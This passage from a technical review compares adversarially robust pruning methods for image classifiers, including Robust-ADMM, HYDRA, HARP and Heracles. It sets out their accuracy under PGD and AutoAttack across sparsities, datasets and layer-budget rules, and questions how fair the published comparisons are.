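HYDRA's advantage is also mostly limited to pruning individual weights. After HYDRA removed half of its filters, a VGG16 reached 52.9% clean and 38.0% robust accuracy, compared with 51.8% and 34.7% after magnitude pruning. With 90% of the filters removed, both methods fell below 19% clean and 17% robust accuracy. Sehwag and colleagues did not compare HYDRA with ADMM for filter pruning, which Ye and colleagues used in their main tests.

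## HARP's tests: extreme sparsity, ImageNet and layer budgets

Robust-ADMM and HYDRA both use uniform budgets, so every layer keeps the same share of its weights. HARP learns the budgets as well as the mask. Zhao and Wressnegger, who presented HARP at ICLR 2023, tested Robust-ADMM at 99.9% sparsity and on ImageNet, where it did badly. When they gave it better layer budgets on CIFAR-10, most of its disadvantage disappeared.

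Like HYDRA, HARP learns a score for each weight of a dense robust network. It also learns a budget for each layer. The scores and budgets together determine the mask m, and HARP adjusts both to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(\theta\odot m,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]+\gamma\,\max\Big(\frac{\|m\|_0}{k}-1,\ 0\Big)$$

The second term is positive only while the whole network keeps more than k weights, so one layer can keep more if another keeps less. For 99% sparsity, the search starts with 10% of the weights in every layer, and γ rises gradually to shrink the network to its target size. No layer can fall below a tenth of the target share. Pruning takes 20 epochs and adversarial fine-tuning 100, as in HYDRA.

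### From 99% to 99.9% sparsity

Zhao and Wressnegger pruned the same dense CIFAR-10 networks with all three methods and attacked the pruned networks with AutoAttack at 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in percent.

| Network | Dense | Sparsity | Robust-ADMM | HYDRA | HARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.89 / 45.30 | 99% | 71.42 / 37.64 | 75.53 / 40.89 | 80.13 / 45.58 |
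| ResNet-18 | 82.89 / 45.30 | 99.9% | 26.39 / 18.80 | 34.55 / 23.97 | 63.80 / 34.32 |
| VGG16 | 79.68 / 42.12 | 99% | 62.28 / 32.21 | 67.33 / 36.15 | 78.21 / 42.48 |
| VGG16 | 79.68 / 42.12 | 99.9% | 21.28 / 16.29 | 23.41 / 19.74 | 59.44 / 32.16 |

At 99% sparsity, ADMM keeps 83% of the dense ResNet-18's robust accuracy and 76% of the VGG16's. HARP loses no robust accuracy on either network, although it trains for fewer epochs than ADMM. At 99.9%, ADMM's networks classify only about a quarter of clean images correctly, compared with a tenth for random guessing. HYDRA's networks are only a little better, while HARP's keep three quarters of the dense networks' robust accuracy. The three methods rank in the same order when training uses TRADES or MART, a variant that gives more weight to misclassified images.

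On SVHN at 99.9% sparsity, four of the six ADMM networks scored exactly 10%. A fifth reached 11.7% clean accuracy, and the sixth reached 25.2% but only 11.5% under AutoAttack. HYDRA's best network had 16.5% robust accuracy, while HARP's three VGG16 networks had between 27% and 32%.

HARP also compares well with DNR, which shifts its layer budgets during training. Zhao and Wressnegger used DNR's training recipe and its seven-step PGD test. At about 95% sparsity, HARP's robust accuracy was roughly 2 points higher than DNR's on both VGG16 and ResNet-18, while its clean accuracy was 1.7 points lower on VGG16 and 0.4 points lower on ResNet-18.

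### Why uniform budgets starve small layers

HYDRA and ADMM choose weights in different ways, but both break down at 99.9% sparsity. Both also use uniform budgets, which prune the same fraction of weights from every layer. In VGG16, the first convolutional layer has 1,728 weights (64 filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels in three color channels), while one of the later layers has 2,359,296 (512 filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels in 512 channels). At 99.9% sparsity, the two layers can keep 2,361 weights between them, and a uniform budget gives the first layer only about two of those.

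A uniform budget leaves the first layer with two weights, so at most two of its 64 filters respond to the image, each to a single color channel. The second layer keeps 37 of its 36,864 weights. If those 37 are spread evenly over the layer's 64 input channels, only about one connects to a working filter, so a single bad choice of which weights to keep can cut the rest of the network off from the image.

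Giving the first layer 150 more weights would reduce the large layer's budget by less than 7%. Two simple rules shift weights between layers in this way without any search.

The first is ERK (Erdős–Rényi kernel), from *Rigging the Lottery* (Evci, Gale and colleagues, 2019). A layer with n input channels, m output channels and filters of w × h pixels has nmwh weights. ERK keeps a number of weights proportional to n + m + w + h, which grows much more slowly than the layer's size. For the two layers above, the sums are 73 and 1,030.

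The second is LAMP, from Lee, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Layer-adaptive sparsity for the Magnitude-based Pruning*. It sorts the weights in each layer from smallest to largest and gives each one the score

$$\text{score}(u)=\frac{W_u^2}{\sum_{v\ge u}W_v^2}$$

The denominator sums the squares of the weight itself and all larger ones in its layer. A layer with weights 1, 2 and 3 has scores of 1/14, 4/13 and 1, as does a layer with weights 10, 20 and 30. LAMP then removes the lowest scores across the whole network. Scores within a layer still rank weights by magnitude, so LAMP only determines how many weights each layer keeps. The largest weight in a layer always scores 1, so no layer is left empty.

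Lee and colleagues derive the score from a bound on how much pruning can change the network's output. The bound depends on the size of the removed weights relative to the rest of their layer. If all weights within each layer were equally large, the scores in each layer would be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, whatever the layer's size, and LAMP would keep the same number of weights in every layer that had enough of them. The table applies the rules to the two VGG16 layers.

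| Rule | Kept of 1,728 | Kept of 2,359,296 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2 (0.1%) | 2,359 (0.1%) |
| ERK | 156 (9%) | 2,205 (0.09%) |
| LAMP, normally distributed weights | about 670 (39%) | about 1,690 (0.07%) |
| LAMP, equally large weights | 1,180 (68%) | 1,181 (0.05%) |

### Robust-ADMM with better budgets

ADMM can use any of these budgets, because its projection only requires the number of weights each layer may keep. Zhao and Wressnegger reran Robust-ADMM and HYDRA on CIFAR-10 with the new budgets, this time measuring robust accuracy only with ten-step PGD. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

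| Network | Sparsity | ADMM, uniform | ADMM, ERK | ADMM, LAMP | HYDRA, uniform | HYDRA, LAMP | HARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99% | 71.42 / 42.31 | 80.36 / 48.38 | 80.64 / 48.28 | 75.53 / 45.84 | 80.16 / 50.07 | 80.25 / 50.36 |
| ResNet-18 | 99.9% | 26.39 / 20.62 | 54.51 / 33.06 | 57.16 / 34.05 | 34.55 / 26.33 | 57.07 / 35.91 | 63.99 / 39.39 |
| VGG16 | 99% | 62.28 / 37.54 | 70.33 / 43.30 | 74.38 / 46.39 | 67.33 / 41.47 | 76.75 / 47.96 | 78.58 / 48.71 |
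| VGG16 | 99.9% | 21.28 / 17.46 | 43.35 / 29.11 | 48.96 / 32.39 | 23.41 / 20.58 | 57.93 / 36.01 | 59.13 / 37.36 |

Using LAMP budgets closes roughly three quarters of ADMM's gap to HARP in robust accuracy in all four cases. The solver stays the same, so the uniform budgets account for most of ADMM's deficit on CIFAR-10. When HYDRA and ADMM both use LAMP budgets, HYDRA is still ahead by 1.6 to 1.9 points in three cases and 3.6 in the fourth. This is a better estimate of the difference between their ways of choosing weights than the earlier comparisons with uniform budgets.

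Results from a third method support the same explanation. Bayesian connectivity sampling, which trains a sparse network from the start, left two of the 1,728 weights in VGG16's first layer at 99.9% sparsity, and the network's accuracy was 10%. When Zhao and Wressnegger started the method from LAMP budgets instead, VGG16 reached 43.77% clean and 30.34% robust accuracy. The same change raised ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 12.78% to 35.21%, within two points of ADMM and HYDRA with the same budgets.

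But networks with uniform budgets don't always collapse. Zhao and Wressnegger also tested HARP with only one of its two parts. One version learned the budgets and ranked weights by their magnitude in the dense network. The other learned the scores and kept uniform budgets. The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under PGD.

| Network | Sparsity | Learned budgets only | Learned scores only | Both |
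|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99% | 76.39 / 46.64 | 72.05 / 43.69 | 80.25 / 50.36 |
| ResNet-18 | 99.9% | 41.66 / 27.54 | 57.66 / 35.92 | 63.99 / 39.39 |
| VGG16 | 99% | 76.17 / 46.74 | 65.09 / 39.80 | 78.50 / 48.71 |
| VGG16 | 99.9% | 36.76 / 28.02 | 50.33 / 34.03 | 59.13 / 37.36 |

At 99.9% sparsity, learned scores with uniform budgets beat ADMM with LAMP budgets by almost 2 points on both networks. A well-chosen mask can evidently leave a usable path through very thin layers. HYDRA also learns scores under uniform budgets, but does 10 to 13 points worse than this version of HARP. The reason is unclear, but some detail of how the two methods train their scores must matter a great deal at this sparsity.

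The "learned budgets only" column ranks weights by plain magnitude, so it also allows a comparison between ADMM and simple pruning. At 99% sparsity, magnitude pruning with learned budgets beats ADMM with uniform budgets by 4.3 points of robust accuracy on ResNet-18 and 9.2 on VGG16. ADMM with LAMP budgets is 1.6 points ahead of it on ResNet-18 and 0.4 behind on VGG16. With good budgets, then, ADMM's more elaborate way of choosing weights adds little at 99% sparsity, but at 99.9% it adds 6.5 points on ResNet-18 and 4.4 on VGG16. The budgets in this comparison are not identical, and Piras and colleagues later ran a closer test using magnitude pruning with LAMP budgets.

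### Heracles and the pruning of whole channels

An earlier attempt to give ADMM uneven budgets had much less effect. *Non-Uniform Adversarially Robust Pruning* (Zhao, Königl and Wressnegger, 2022) introduced Heracles, which finds budgets by reinforcement learning. An agent proposes a budget for each layer in turn. Heracles prunes by magnitude to those budgets, and the agent's reward is the sum of clean and robust accuracy on held-out images. After 400 trials, ADMM or HYDRA prunes the network to the best budgets found.

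The next table shows robust accuracy under ten steps of PGD for ADMM at 99% sparsity.

| Dataset | Network | Uniform budgets | Heracles budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 40.35 | 40.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 31.10 | 33.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-4 | 36.28 | 37.09 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 42.81 | 45.92 |
| SVHN | VGG16 | 24.34 | 47.58 |
| SVHN | WideResNet-28-4 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

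On CIFAR-10, the gains are at most 2 points, compared with 6 and 9 for LAMP. The search is the likely reason. Heracles computes the reward before any fine-tuning, when a network at 99% sparsity does little better than guessing, so the reward barely distinguishes better budgets from worse ones. Zhao and colleagues report that the search explored poorly at this sparsity and found budgets only about as good as uniform ones.

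Uniform budgets can't explain why ADMM stayed at chance with WideResNet on SVHN, because HYDRA reached 49.24% there with uniform budgets. The result looks more like ADMM's failure to converge on MobileNet in the HYDRA paper.

Heracles also compares ADMM with HYDRA when pruning removes whole channels, a comparison missing from the HYDRA paper. ADMM does better in this setting. These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the channels kept.

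| Network | ADMM, uniform | ADMM, Heracles | HYDRA, uniform | HYDRA, Heracles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 32.65 | 41.38 | 10.00 | 38.70 |
| ResNet-18 | 37.79 | 41.71 | 10.00 | 40.83 |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 37.59 | 40.56 | 10.00 | 37.70 |

With uniform budgets, all three HYDRA networks collapse and none of the ADMM networks do. With the better budgets, ADMM still leads by 0.9 to 2.9 points. This may be because ADMM trains the weights while it prunes, which HYDRA doesn't do. But HARP doesn't do this either, and in a later test of channel pruning it matched ADMM up to a fourfold cut in computation and beat it at tenfold and twentyfold cuts.

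### ImageNet

For ImageNet, Zhao and Wressnegger pruned a ResNet-50. They used "free" adversarial training, which saves computation by reusing each gradient computation to update both the weights and the perturbation. The dense network had 60.25% clean accuracy and 28.79% robust accuracy against AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Sparsity | Robust-ADMM | HYDRA | HARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35.26 / 11.01 | 49.44 / 19.88 | 55.21 / 22.57 |
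| 99% | 11.41 / 3.69 | 27.00 / 10.09 | 34.62 / 11.24 |

On ImageNet at 90% sparsity, ADMM keeps only 38% of the dense network's robust accuracy, while HYDRA keeps 69% and HARP 78%. None of the three does well at 99%. On CIFAR-10, 90% sparsity does little harm.

In these results, HYDRA is 8.9 points more robust than ADMM at 90% sparsity with the same uniform budgets, so something other than the budgets must cause that gap. Heracles budgets raised ADMM's robust accuracy under PGD by one point, from 14.89% to 15.89%, while HYDRA had about 23% with either set of budgets.

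Nobody appears to have run ADMM with LAMP or ERK on ImageNet, and HYDRA's results with them are discouraging. At 90% sparsity, HYDRA's robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 19.76% to 17.42% with ERK and 16.95% with LAMP. At 99%, it fell from 10.01% to 8.64% with ERK and 7.78% with LAMP.

The last layer may be part of the problem. In ResNet-50, it connects 2,048 features to 1,000 classes, so a uniform budget at 99% sparsity leaves about 20 weights per class. A rule that kept the same number of weights in every layer, as LAMP does when weights are equally large, would leave fewer than five per class, because the remaining 1% of about 25.5 million weights would be split evenly across 54 layers. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and the same rule does no such damage there. HARP's learned budgets for ImageNet keep more weights in the early layers and the last one.

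ADMM's poor result may also come from its settings. HARP's pruning stage on ImageNet lasted 5 epochs, followed by 25 of fine-tuning. It is unclear whether ADMM, which had 100 pruning epochs on CIFAR-10, got a similarly short stage on ImageNet. If it did, the dual variable had few rounds to correct a bad early choice. Zhao and Wressnegger also don't give the value of ρ. ADMM can work on ImageNet, at least at lower sparsity. When Zhao and colleagues removed half the channels with uniform budgets, it reached 21.19% robust accuracy under PGD, close to HYDRA's 21.45%.

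### How far to trust the comparisons

The budget experiment used only PGD, but on CIFAR-10 this probably doesn't change its conclusion. In the tests with both attacks at 99% sparsity, robust accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than under PGD by similar amounts for ADMM, HYDRA and HARP, between 4.7 and 6.1 points. PGD is less reliable on SVHN. A ResNet-18 that HARP pruned to 99% after TRADES training had 57.80% robust accuracy under PGD, slightly more than the dense network and 8.7 points more than HYDRA's. Under AutoAttack it had 36.42%, 5.7 points less than the dense network and 4.3 less than HYDRA's. This discrepancy also casts some doubt on the large SVHN gain from Heracles, since Zhao and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack.

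A bigger concern is that all the ADMM runs so far in this section come from researchers with a competing method, and ADMM's results differ between their two papers. For a VGG16 on CIFAR-10 at 99% sparsity with uniform budgets, ADMM's robust accuracy under PGD is 31.10% in the Heracles paper and 37.54% in the HARP paper. HYDRA's accuracy changed by only 2.1 points and the dense network's by 1.3. On SVHN, ADMM's accuracy with the same architecture rose from 24.34% to 37.08%, although the dense network in the HARP paper was less robust. Measured against the HARP paper's ADMM result on SVHN, the 23-point gain from Heracles budgets would have been about 10 points.

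HARP's own figures also vary between papers. *S2AP*, whose authors include both of HARP's, repeated the TRADES test on a ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity. HARP's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 42.24%, down from 45.53% in the original paper, and HYDRA's was 36.10%, down from 41.99%. HARP's lead over HYDRA grew, but both figures fell by more than many of the gaps between methods. The new tests did not include ADMM.

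*Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a more recent paper from another group, does include it in its tests. The paper proposes a method called TSCNC, which chooses which weights to prune by estimating how much their removal would change the adversarial loss, then trains the sparse network with a penalty on the size of each layer's weights. The penalty is meant to keep the layers well-conditioned, so that they don't amplify some changes in their input far more than others. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

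| Network | Sparsity | Robust-ADMM | ATMC | HYDRA | TSCNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 90% | 39.27 | 40.46 | 42.55 | 49.49 |
| VGG16 | 95% | 35.71 | 38.13 | 40.19 | 46.43 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 90% | 46.45 | 47.54 | 49.16 | 54.09 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 95% | 42.17 | 44.03 | 47.46 | 53.54 |

ADMM comes last in every row. ATMC beats it by about 1 point at 90% sparsity and about 2 points at 95%. ATMC lets layers keep different shares of their weights, and its lead grows with sparsity, as the budget explanation predicts. TSCNC also has uneven budgets and prunes the first layers least. But ATMC's factorization could account for some of its lead, and HYDRA beats ATMC even though HYDRA's budgets are uniform.

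Feng and colleagues don't give the settings for their ADMM and ATMC runs. Some of their WideResNet figures appear in two tables under different attack names, though the AutoAttack figures match. Their tests stop at 95% sparsity, well below the sparsity at which ADMM collapsed on CIFAR-10.

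## An independent retest with AutoAttack

Piras and colleagues reran published pruning methods in 2024 and, unlike the groups behind the earlier tests, had no method of their own to promote. They found usable code for 11 of the 26 methods in their survey. They pruned ResNet-18 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, removing 90%, 95% or 99% of individual weights, or 50%, 75% or 90% of whole filters. This produced 168 networks, not all of which trained successfully. They attacked the networks with AutoAttack at 8/255 on the full test set.

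The retest included two ADMM methods, Robust-ADMM and PwoA. DNR is in the survey but has no results, and ATMC is not among the 26 methods.

### How much Robust-ADMM keeps

The table shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack, for single-weight pruning on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Dense | 90% sparsity | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.06 / 44.42 | 80.54 / 43.68 | 79.33 / 42.56 | 71.17 / 37.21 |
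| VGG16 | 74.65 / 41.59 | 74.76 / 39.92 | 72.67 / 38.44 | 57.69 / 31.30 |

At 90% sparsity, Robust-ADMM keeps 98% of the dense ResNet-18's robust accuracy and 96% of the dense VGG16's, with no loss of clean accuracy. At 99% sparsity, it keeps 84% of the ResNet-18's robust accuracy and 75% of the VGG16's.

The figures at 99% are close to the 37.64% and 32.21% that Zhao and Wressnegger measured under the same attack in the HARP paper. This makes it less likely that they handicapped ADMM in those runs. But both groups may have used the same public code and settings, so better tuning could still improve the result.

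HYDRA's advantage is smaller in this retest than in its own paper. On ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity, it leads Robust-ADMM by 1.6 points of robust accuracy, compared with 5.5 in the HYDRA paper, and at 90% and 95% the two are level. HYDRA started from a dense ResNet-18 that was 2.5 points more robust, so pruning reduced its robust accuracy slightly more than it reduced Robust-ADMM's. On VGG16, HYDRA leads by about 4 points at every sparsity.

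With 90% filter pruning, Robust-ADMM's robust accuracy is 37.30% on ResNet-18 and 31.79% on VGG16, almost the same as with 99% of individual weights removed. If 90% refers to the share of filters removed, the similarity makes sense, because only about 1% of the weights would still affect the output.

### Against magnitude pruning

Piras and colleagues noticed that papers with elaborate pruning rules rarely compare them with a simple one. They therefore pruned both architectures by magnitude, first plainly and then with LAMP budgets, which let layers keep different shares of their weights without extra computation. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of ADMM with the prune-then-fine-tune pipeline under AutoAttack. All figures are robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the last two columns give ADMM's lead in percentage points.

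| Network | Sparsity | Robust-ADMM | Magnitude | Magnitude, LAMP | Lead over magnitude | Lead over magnitude with LAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90% | 43.68 | 39.69 | 42.19 | 3.99 | 1.49 |
| ResNet-18 | 95% | 42.56 | 37.57 | 39.94 | 4.99 | 2.62 |
| ResNet-18 | 99% | 37.21 | 30.04 | 36.98 | 7.17 | 0.23 |
| VGG16 | 90% | 39.92 | 35.54 | 40.12 | 4.38 | −0.20 |
| VGG16 | 95% | 38.44 | 32.47 | 37.81 | 5.97 | 0.63 |
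| VGG16 | 99% | 31.30 | 27.52 | 33.07 | 3.78 | −1.77 |

ADMM beats plain magnitude pruning in every comparison, by 5.0 points on average. When magnitude pruning uses LAMP budgets, ADMM's average lead falls to 0.5 points, and magnitude pruning does better on VGG16 at 99% sparsity. With 10,000 test images, each figure has a standard error of about half a point, not counting variation between training runs, so most of the gaps in the last column could be noise.

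ADMM could also use LAMP budgets. If they helped as much as they did in the HARP paper, ADMM would lead magnitude pruning with LAMP by 6 to 7 points at 99% sparsity. But in the HARP paper, magnitude pruning with learned budgets came within 2 points of ADMM with LAMP. These results are hard to reconcile unless the benchmark's magnitude runs were unusually weak.

### Was the baseline fair?

In reporting the magnitude-pruning runs, Piras and colleagues don't say which dense networks they pruned or how long they fine-tuned them. Their list of dense networks covers five methods, but not magnitude pruning. They also don't give clean accuracy for these runs, so one method may have given up some accuracy on clean inputs for robustness.

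The starting network matters a lot, because the dense ResNet-18s on that list range from 43.50% to 49.48% robust accuracy. If the magnitude runs started from a more robust network than the ADMM runs did, the table understates what ADMM adds. But if the magnitude runs got no extra epochs to match ADMM's pruning stage, the difference in training length could favor ADMM.

Two earlier results point to a weak baseline:

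- The HARP paper's magnitude-pruned networks with learned budgets would score about 41% under AutoAttack at 99% sparsity, if it lowered their PGD results by the same 5 or 6 points as those of the paper's other networks. The benchmark's magnitude runs with LAMP reached 37% and 33%. Learned budgets may be somewhat better than LAMP's, but HYDRA with LAMP came within a point of HARP at this sparsity, so the budgets probably don't explain the whole difference.
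- Chen and colleagues pruned a ResNet-18 once by magnitude to 90% sparsity and reached 49.31% under PGD. Their other methods scored 4.5 to 5.7 points lower in the benchmark at that sparsity than in their own PGD tests. A similar drop would leave about 44%, level with Robust-ADMM and 4 points above the benchmark's magnitude run.

ADMM's lead of 4 to 7 points over plain magnitude pruning is therefore probably overstated. The gain from LAMP, 2.4 to 6.9 points, is more trustworthy because the two sets of magnitude runs presumably share a starting network and a training schedule.

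### PwoA and the leading methods

PwoA started from HARP's dense networks, which had 49.48% robust accuracy on ResNet-18 and 45.09% on VGG16.

| Network | Method | 90% sparsity | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PwoA | 83.29 / 45.35 | 82.58 / 41.25 | 76.33 / 28.95 |
| ResNet-18 | Robust-ADMM | 80.54 / 43.68 | 79.33 / 42.56 | 71.17 / 37.21 |
| VGG16 | PwoA | 67.50 / 30.49 | 65.85 / 26.39 | 58.36 / 15.43 |
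| VGG16 | Robust-ADMM | 74.76 / 39.92 | 72.67 / 38.44 | 57.69 / 31.30 |

On ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, PwoA is 1.7 points more robust than Robust-ADMM, whose dense network was weaker. At 99% sparsity, PwoA is 8.3 points less robust, although its clean accuracy is higher. This fits the results in PwoA's own paper, where training without adversarial examples reduced robustness more as sparsity rose.

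The VGG16 results seem partly due to poor tuning. Clean accuracy fell by almost 13 points at 90% sparsity, whereas the PwoA paper reports almost no loss at 93.75% on a WideResNet, with loss weights tuned for each result. But at 99% sparsity, PwoA is less robust than plain magnitude pruning on both architectures. The magnitude runs must have included adversarial fine-tuning to be as robust as they were, so at this sparsity the adversarial examples seem to help more than the ADMM stage.

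The best methods without ADMM were Flying Bird and HARP. Flying Bird led at 90% and 95% sparsity on both architectures, with 46.49% and 46.10% on ResNet-18. HARP led at 99% sparsity, with 45.50% on ResNet-18 and 42.02% on VGG16. Piras and colleagues attribute the success of both methods to their layer budgets, which they adjust while pruning.

This ranking applies to one perturbation limit. For Flying Bird, HARP and HYDRA, the researchers also estimated the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer for each image, which gives robust accuracy at every limit from a single attack. HARP was the most robust of the three against small perturbations, Flying Bird in a narrow range around 8/255, and HYDRA against large ones. The researchers did not plot results for Robust-ADMM.

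The benchmark has a public leaderboard and accepts new methods. *S2AP*, which Piras and other members of the benchmark team wrote with HARP's authors in 2025, reports higher figures at moderate sparsity. Its version of HARP reaches 50.34% under AutoAttack on a ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, about a point above the dense network. At 99% sparsity it reaches 42.98%, below HARP's 45.50% in the benchmark. The networks in *S2AP* used TRADES throughout, and with it, unmodified HARP reached 49.47% at 90% sparsity. Much of the improvement over the benchmark may therefore come from the TRADES loss, which Robust-ADMM could also use.

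*S2AP* also complicates the explanation based on budgets, because its results show that learned budgets don't help everywhere. On SVHN with a ResNet-18, HYDRA, which keeps the same share of weights in every layer, was more robust than HARP, which learns each layer's share, at all four sparsities, and by 5.6 points at 99%.

The same paper measured robust accuracy before and after fine-tuning. HARP's ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity barely changed, going from 49.42% to 49.47%. For VGG16 at 99% sparsity, fine-tuning raised HARP's robust accuracy from 24.22% to 41.38% and HYDRA's from 20.54% to 33.24%. At extreme sparsity, much of the final robust accuracy therefore depends on fine-tuning as well as the learned mask.

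### Failed runs on SVHN

Robust-ADMM produced no usable SVHN results for ResNet-18 at any sparsity, and none for filter pruning on either architecture. Its three VGG16 networks trained, but erratically. The dense network had 78.99% clean and 43.89% robust accuracy, and the pruned ones scored as follows:

| Sparsity | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62.25 | 44.40 |
| 95% | 52.24 | 42.99 |
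| 99% | 64.91 | 37.91 |

The network at 95% misclassifies almost half of the unmodified images, although the results at 90% and 95% would look successful judging by robust accuracy alone. Clean accuracy also rises by 13 points when more weights are removed, which should not happen, so at least one of these runs probably went wrong in training.

The published Robust-ADMM code did not support SVHN, so Piras and colleagues added that support themselves. The fault could lie in their adaptation, so they treat CIFAR-10 as their main evidence. But ADMM also stayed at chance on SVHN in some of the Heracles and HARP tests. The dense ResNet-18 for Robust-ADMM trained normally, reaching 84.90% clean and 41.23% robust accuracy, so the failure occurred during pruning or fine-tuning. PwoA, which uses the same kind of projection and dual update, trained in all 12 SVHN settings. The cause is therefore more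 likely to be the combination of ADMM with an adversarial loss, or its settings, than the solver alone.

### How much PGD overestimated

To check earlier claims, Piras and colleagues compared the PGD results in the original papers with their own AutoAttack results. For Robust-ADMM with single-weight pruning, robust accuracy fell from 47.00% under PGD to 43.68% under AutoAttack on ResNet-18, and from 45.00% to 39.92% on VGG16.

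However, the original networks had 93.75% of their weights removed, and the new ones had 90%. Piras and colleagues reply that the less sparse network should be more robust, so the mismatch makes the overestimate look smaller than it is. That is a reasonable argument about the direction of the effect, but it means the differences of 3.3 and 5.1 points don't measure the size of the overestimate. The new networks also come from new training runs. For filter pruning at 50% and 75%, where the sparsities match, the differences are 2.3 to 3.3 points.

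A stronger attack also lowers the dense network's score. Ye and colleagues reported 49.31% for their dense ResNet-18 under PGD, and the dense network in the benchmark has 44.42% under AutoAttack. Robust-ADMM kept 95% of the dense network's robust accuracy in the original test and 98% in the retest. PGD overstated the pruned networks' robust accuracy, but it didn't overstate the share they kept after pruning.

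*Samples on Thin Ice* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2023), an earlier test by the same group, matched the sparsities. It ran AutoAttack on 12 CIFAR-10 networks from ATMC, HYDRA and Robust-ADMM. Each table cell gives the robust accuracy from the original paper or its code, then the accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Method | Network | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-ADMM | ResNet-18 | 43.37 / 44.07 | 44.17 / 43.00 |
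| Robust-ADMM | VGG16 | 43.56 / 40.50 | 43.96 / 38.20 |
| ATMC | ResNet-18 | 41.83 / 36.90 | 42.75 / 35.70 |
| ATMC | ResNet-34 | 43.78 / 38.20 | 43.24 / 36.30 |
| HYDRA | VGG16 | 49.50 / 46.70 | 48.70 / 45.10 |
| HYDRA | WideResNet-28-4 | 55.20 / 52.80 | 54.20 / 50.90 |

One Robust-ADMM network scores 0.7 points higher under the stronger attack, but this difference is well within chance because the AutoAttack figures come from 1,000 images and have a standard error of about 1.6 points. HYDRA's high scores aren't comparable with the others, because its reported VGG16 figures match those it got when trained with 500,000 extra images.

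ATMC had the largest overestimates, between 4.9 and 7.1 points. On ResNet-18, its accuracy under AutoAttack was about 7 points lower than Robust-ADMM's, while its clean accuracy was about 4 points higher. Feng and colleagues instead found ATMC ahead of Robust-ADMM on VGG16 and a WideResNet. Most of ATMC's published experiments used a perturbation limit of 4/255, and training at that limit would produce the higher clean and lower robust accuracy seen on ResNet-18. It is hard to say which method is better without knowing the training limit in the 2023 runs.

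### Which images pruning loses

*Samples on Thin Ice* also examines where a pruned network goes wrong. For each clean test image, Piras and colleagues estimated the distance to the dense network's decision boundary by searching for the smallest perturbation that changes that network's prediction. They then counted the images that only the dense network classified correctly ("lost") and those that only the pruned network did ("gained").

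| Method | Network | Sparsity | Lost | Gained | Lost image closer to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-ADMM | ResNet-18 | 90% | 3.71% | 5.04% | 90% |
| Robust-ADMM | ResNet-18 | 95% | 4.53% | 4.58% | 89% |
| Robust-ADMM | VGG16 | 90% | 4.24% | 4.29% | 91% |
| Robust-ADMM | VGG16 | 95% | 5.98% | 4.00% | 91% |
| HYDRA | VGG16 | 90% | 3.60% | 1.43% | 95% |
| HYDRA | VGG16 | 95% | 4.91% | 1.08% | 94% |

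The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen lost image was closer to the boundary than a randomly chosen image that both networks got right. Even at 90% sparsity, where ADMM's clean accuracy hardly changes, the pruned VGG16 differs from the dense one on 8.5% of the images, compared with 5.0% for HYDRA. ADMM keeps training the weights while it prunes, so its boundary has more opportunity to move in both directions.

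These results help explain why clean accuracy can fall before robust accuracy does. An image very close to the decision boundary doesn't count toward robust accuracy even before pruning, because an attacker can push it across. If pruning makes the network misclassify that image without an attack, clean accuracy falls but robust accuracy stays the same, much as it did for ADMM's VGG16 at 95% sparsity in the HYDRA paper.

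Pruning may not have caused all of the changes. More adversarial training would also move the boundary of a dense network, and the images closest to it would be the first to change sides. The study did not include a dense network given the same extra training, so it can't separate the two effects. Piras and colleagues propose weighting training images by their distance to the boundary, but they did not test whether that makes pruned networks more robust.
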